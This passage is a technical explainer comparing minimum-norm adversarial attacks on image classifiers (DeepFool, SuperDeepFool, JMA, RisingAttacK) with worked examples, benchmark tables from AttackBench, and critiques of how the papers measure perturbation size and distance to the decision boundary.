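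The DeepFool paper describes the algorithm as greedy and says that it may not converge to the optimal perturbation. The algorithm found smaller perturbations than the other methods available in 2015, but that comparison doesn't show how far its perturbations were from the minimum.

### Why short steps can add up to a long one

Each step minimises the distance from the current point to the linearised boundary, not the total distance from the original image. Two example scores, each a function of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, show how this can fail. In both, the label flips when the score reaches zero, and the lengths exclude the 2% overshoot.

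| Score | Start | DeepFool | After searching back | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x₂ − x₁² | (0.2, 0) | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.700 |
| 1 − x₂ + x₁² | (1, 0) | 1.428 | 1.428 | 1.295 |

With the first score, one step of (0.33, 0.83) changes the label but overshoots the boundary. A search along the straight line back to the start finds the boundary crossing at (0.5, 0.75). The perturbation to that point is still 15% longer than the minimum because it follows the direction of the gradient at the start, which doesn't point toward the nearest boundary point.

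With the second score, the loop changes direction as it runs. Its first step is (−0.8, 0.4), its second is (−0.22, 0.55), and the rest are tiny. A final search back along the line to the starting point can correct the perturbation's length but not its direction, and here it gains nothing because the loop ends almost exactly on the boundary, near (−0.02, 1.00).

A minimal perturbation has to end on the boundary and be perpendicular to it there. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested DeepFool's perturbations against both conditions. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that most of the perturbations could be shortened to about 90% of their original length and still fool the network. The perturbations were also often far from perpendicular to the boundary.

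Their remedy alternates DeepFool's steps with a projection. If r is the perturbation so far and q is the gradient of the score at its endpoint, the projection replaces r with

(r·q / ‖q‖²) q,

which turns the perturbation towards the perpendicular and never lengthens it. In the first example, one projection followed by a search back gives a length of 0.710, within 2% of the minimum.

The best version of SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, then projects once, and repeats both steps if the projection undoes the change. On a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the median perturbation from DeepFool's 0.15 to 0.10 but increased the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. If DeepFool overshot by about 10% on this network too, searching back along the same direction would have reduced 0.15 only to about 0.135, so most of the excess over 0.10 came from the perturbation's direction.

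Even a perturbation that passes both tests may not be minimal. If the first example starts at (0, 0) instead, DeepFool goes straight to (0, 1), which is on the boundary, and the step is perpendicular to the boundary there. But the boundary points (±0.71, 0.5) are closer to the start, at a distance of 0.866 instead of 1. The projection leaves (0, 1) where it is, so SuperDeepFool wouldn't find the closer points.

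### JMA: solving the linearised problem exactly

DeepFool can end at any new label and handles one rival class at a time. The JMA attack, which Tondi and colleagues published in 2024, with a journal version in 2025, is designed to reach a chosen class and takes every rival class into account.

Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input, and d the attack's change to the logits. The matrix C has one row per rival, with 1 in the target's position and −1 in the rival's, so Cd lists how much the target gains on each rival. The target's logit is at least as high as every rival's when Cd ≥ g, where g lists how far the target starts below each rival.

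For a fixed d, the shortest input change in the linearised network is the pseudoinverse solution from before, δ_x = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d if J has full row rank. JMA chooses the d for which this change is shortest:

minimise ½dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d subject to Cd ≥ g.

Tondi and colleagues solve this through its Wolfe dual. Setting the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = JJᵀCᵀλ, where λ holds one non-negative multiplier per rival, and substituting this leaves the earlier dual problem with CJ in place of A. Putting d back into the formula for the input change cancels the inverse:

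δ_x = JᵀCᵀλ.

The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum, with non-negative weights, of the gradients of the target's leads over its rivals. When only one rival has a positive weight, the perturbation is the pairwise step against that rival.

For example, take the three-class head at h = (4, 1) with target 2, and the feature extractor diag(1, 0.1). The shortest embedding change, (−3.3, 1.1), needs an input change of length 11.5. JMA would instead give the input change (−3.66, 0.12), which has length 3.66 and makes the scores of classes 2 and 3 equal at the embedding (0.34, 1.01).

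If the network were linear, one such step would always succeed. Because it isn't, JMA runs a loop:

1. Solve the linearised problem and try the full step.
2. If the step reaches the target class, search back for a shorter perturbation and stop.
3. If it doesn't, undo the step, move only a distance ε in its direction, and linearise again.

JMA also clips the pixels to their valid range after each full step. (The text describes the final search as running back to the original image, but the printed algorithm searches only along the last step. After several rounds these are different lines.)

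Each new round minimises the length of the next step, not the distance from the original image. JMA is therefore greedy in the same way as DeepFool, although it solves each round's problem exactly.

### How JMA compared with a slower attack

Tondi and colleagues compared JMA with Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack on a network that classifies traffic signs. C&W uses gradient descent to minimise the squared length of the whole perturbation plus a penalty for any amount by which another class's score still exceeds the target's. It repeats this with different penalty weights.

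| Attack | Success | Reported distortion | Average updates | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMA, ε = 0.05 | 81% | 0.00016 | 50.7 | 7.4 |
| JMA, ε = 0.2 | 94% | 0.00026 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| JMA, ε = 0.6 | 98% | 0.00043 | 16.2 | 2.5 |
| C&W, up to 2,000 updates | 75% | 0.000077 | 1,661 | 875 |
| C&W, up to 5,000 updates | 82% | 0.000079 | 3,578 | 1,885 |

JMA's update counts include six steps of the final search, so it linearised the network about 11 to 46 times per successful attack. On a second task, with 2,000 ImageNet classes, it succeeded on 99% to 100% of images in an average of 12 to 27 updates, or about 7 to 22 linearisations. That test did not include C&W.

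At about 81% success on traffic signs, C&W's distortion was half of JMA's, but C&W took about 250 times as long to run. Tondi and colleagues call their distortion measure the mean square error, but their printed formula is for its square root. The reported values fit the mean square error better. In the ImageNet test with ε = 1, JMA moved each image about six times by a distance of 1 before the successful step, but under the printed formula the total perturbation would be only about 0.02 long. If the reported distortions are mean squares, JMA's perturbations on traffic signs were about 1.4 times as long as C&W's, rather than twice as long.

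Tondi and colleagues attribute the difference to JMA's tendency to change all the outputs, whereas C&W mainly raises the target's. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because the inequalities in JMA's problem don't require unnecessary changes. C&W also penalises the distance from the original image at every update, so it can still shorten and turn the perturbation after reaching the target class, whereas JMA stops changing direction at that point. The distortions are averages over each method's successful attacks, so they may cover different images.

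The path taken by the iterations strongly affects the result. Increasing JMA's step size ε from 0.05 to 0.6 raised its success rate and reduced the number of linearisations, but nearly tripled the distortion.

In other settings, JMA almost worked in one step. In one CIFAR-10 network, each class had a code of several bits, and the network predicted the class whose code best matched its output. With the largest ε, JMA succeeded on every image with an average of 6.10 updates. Six of these were search steps, so at least 90% of the images needed only one linearisation.

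Tondi and colleagues report that JMA occasionally failed after many rounds because J no longer had full rank. The formula for δ_x contains no inverse, so the linearised problem may still be solvable when J has low rank.

### RisingAttacK: measuring from the original image

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) presented RisingAttacK. Like its predecessor QuadAttacK, RisingAttacK makes the network rank K chosen classes highest, in a chosen order, but it solves its quadratic programme in the image rather than the embedding.

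In each round, RisingAttacK linearises the ranking constraints at a reference image and looks for the nearest image that satisfies them. The reference can be the current image, which produces greedy steps like JMA's, or the original image, which makes the optimisation minimise the total perturbation.

A related method linearises at the current point but measures the distance from the original point. The trade-off is that it can get close to the true minimum but may never flip the label. For the score 1 − x₂ − x₁², starting at (0.2, 0), successive rounds give perturbations of length 0.891, 0.733 and 0.701, all of which flip the label. The true minimum is 0.700. For 1 − x₂ + x₁², starting at (1, 0), the method ends up alternating between points near (0.11, 0.59) and (0.75, 1.15), neither of which flips the label.

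RisingAttacK therefore uses the original image as its anchor while it keeps finding successful perturbations, and switches to the current image if too many rounds pass without success.

Two reductions make the programme small enough to solve. The first replaces the 1,000 logits with the K targets' logits, the 5K highest other logits and a smooth maximum of the rest, leaving seven numbers when there is one target. As printed, the constraints also require the highest non-target classes to keep their current order, which the attack doesn't need.

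The second reduction uses the SVD of the constraint matrix, A = UΣVᵀ. As with the pseudoinverse, the perturbation is a combination of the right singular vectors (columns of V) with positive singular values. For a single target, this reduces the unknowns from 150,528 pixel values to six coefficients.

However, the paper then multiplies the inequalities by Uᵀ, as if they were equations. This isn't valid, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. In the three-class example with target 2, the printed programme could return the pseudoinverse step (−4, −1), just one of that step's two singular components, or no step at all, depending on the signs of the singular vectors, which the software chooses arbitrarily. Keeping U on the left gives the constraint UΣc ≥ g for coefficients c, which yields the correct step, (−3.3, 1.1). The code may do this, since the attack works well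 in practice.

The table shows the results for a single target on ImageNet, with average Euclidean lengths over successful attacks. (The paper's column headings for Euclidean length and the sum of absolute changes appear to be swapped, since the sum can't be the smaller of the two.)

| Network | QuadAttacK, 60 steps | RisingAttacK, 30 steps | RisingAttacK, 60 steps | RisingAttacK's success, 60 steps |
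|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.44 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 99.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 100% |
| ViT-B | 1.57 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 93.9% |
| DeiT-B | 1.39 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 97.9% |

QuadAttacK succeeded in at least 99.9% of these trials, but its perturbations were two to four times as long. RisingAttacK's perturbations shrank by about a third between 30 and 60 steps, so they probably hadn't reached the minimum by then.

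With 30 ordered targets on ResNet-50, RisingAttacK raised the success rate from 20.8% to 66.4%, but took 17 seconds per image instead of 3.4. With five targets on ViT-B, however, it succeeded in 57.1% of trials, while QuadAttacK succeeded in 99.8%. Paniagua and colleagues still count this as a win for RisingAttacK because their combined score multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. RisingAttacK's successful attacks may have been on easier images, which would make its perturbation sizes look better.

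QuadAttacK might also have done better with more tuning. For ten targets on ResNet-50, RisingAttacK's perturbations averaged 2.08 in length in a single run of 60 steps, slightly longer than the 1.94 that QuadAttacK reached with nine settings. In its experiments, the paper compares RisingAttacK only with QuadAttacK, not with general minimum-norm attacks.

### Benchmarks and upper bounds

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks that can change the label to any other. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The benchmark estimates the minimum perturbation for each image as the smallest that any attack found. An attack scores 100 if it always matches this estimate, and 0 if it finds nothing within the range of sizes tested.

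These are some of the results for Euclidean length on five CIFAR-10 networks, four of which had defences:

| Attack | Success at any size | Score | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 100% | 92.9 | 998 | 278 |
| APGD | 100% | 92.9 | 755 | 709 |
| FMN | 99.5% | 90.8 | 998 | 275 |
| DeepFool (Foolbox library) | 98.6% | 40.6 | 255 | 21 |
| DeepFool (ART library) | 84.9% | 32.3 | 1,341 | 318 |

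DDN takes gradient steps of a controlled length, then rescales the perturbation to a radius that shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. It keeps searching for shorter perturbations after the label first changes, whereas DeepFool stops. DeepFool scores low partly because it stops early, which also makes its Foolbox implementation about 13 times faster than DDN.

Implementation details can matter as much as the algorithm. When perturbation size was measured as the sum of absolute changes, APGD scored 90.9 in its original code but about 26 in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attributed the lower score to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the budget before the attack could try smaller perturbations.

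No attack scored 100 on average across the networks, so even the best missed some shorter perturbations that others found. Even a score of 100 wouldn't prove that an attack had found the true minimum, because all the attacks might have missed a shorter perturbation.

A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Running several attacks and keeping the shortest result can tighten that bound, but a lower bound requires a proof, such as a certified radius. If the shortest perturbation found to change the label has length 0.5, and a certificate rules out any shorter than 0.2, the true distance is between 0.2 and 0.5.

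Comparing upper bounds can be misleading if they are loose by different amounts. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this by training a CIFAR-10 network further on images produced by the fast gradient sign method. The network's robustness appeared to improve much more when measured with that same method than with DeepFool. DeepFool also showed an initial loss of robustness that the cruder method did not.

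The same problem affects studies that use DeepFool to measure distance to the decision boundary. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the length of DeepFool's perturbation, in place of the exact distance, over 40 rounds of training on clothing images. The average length jumped after the first round and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. They conclude that the boundary moves closer to the images during training.

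That may be right, but DeepFool's error could also have changed as the network trained. Proving that the boundary moved closer to a particular image would require a lower bound on the image's distance to the boundary at the earlier stage that is larger than the distance DeepFool finds at the later one.
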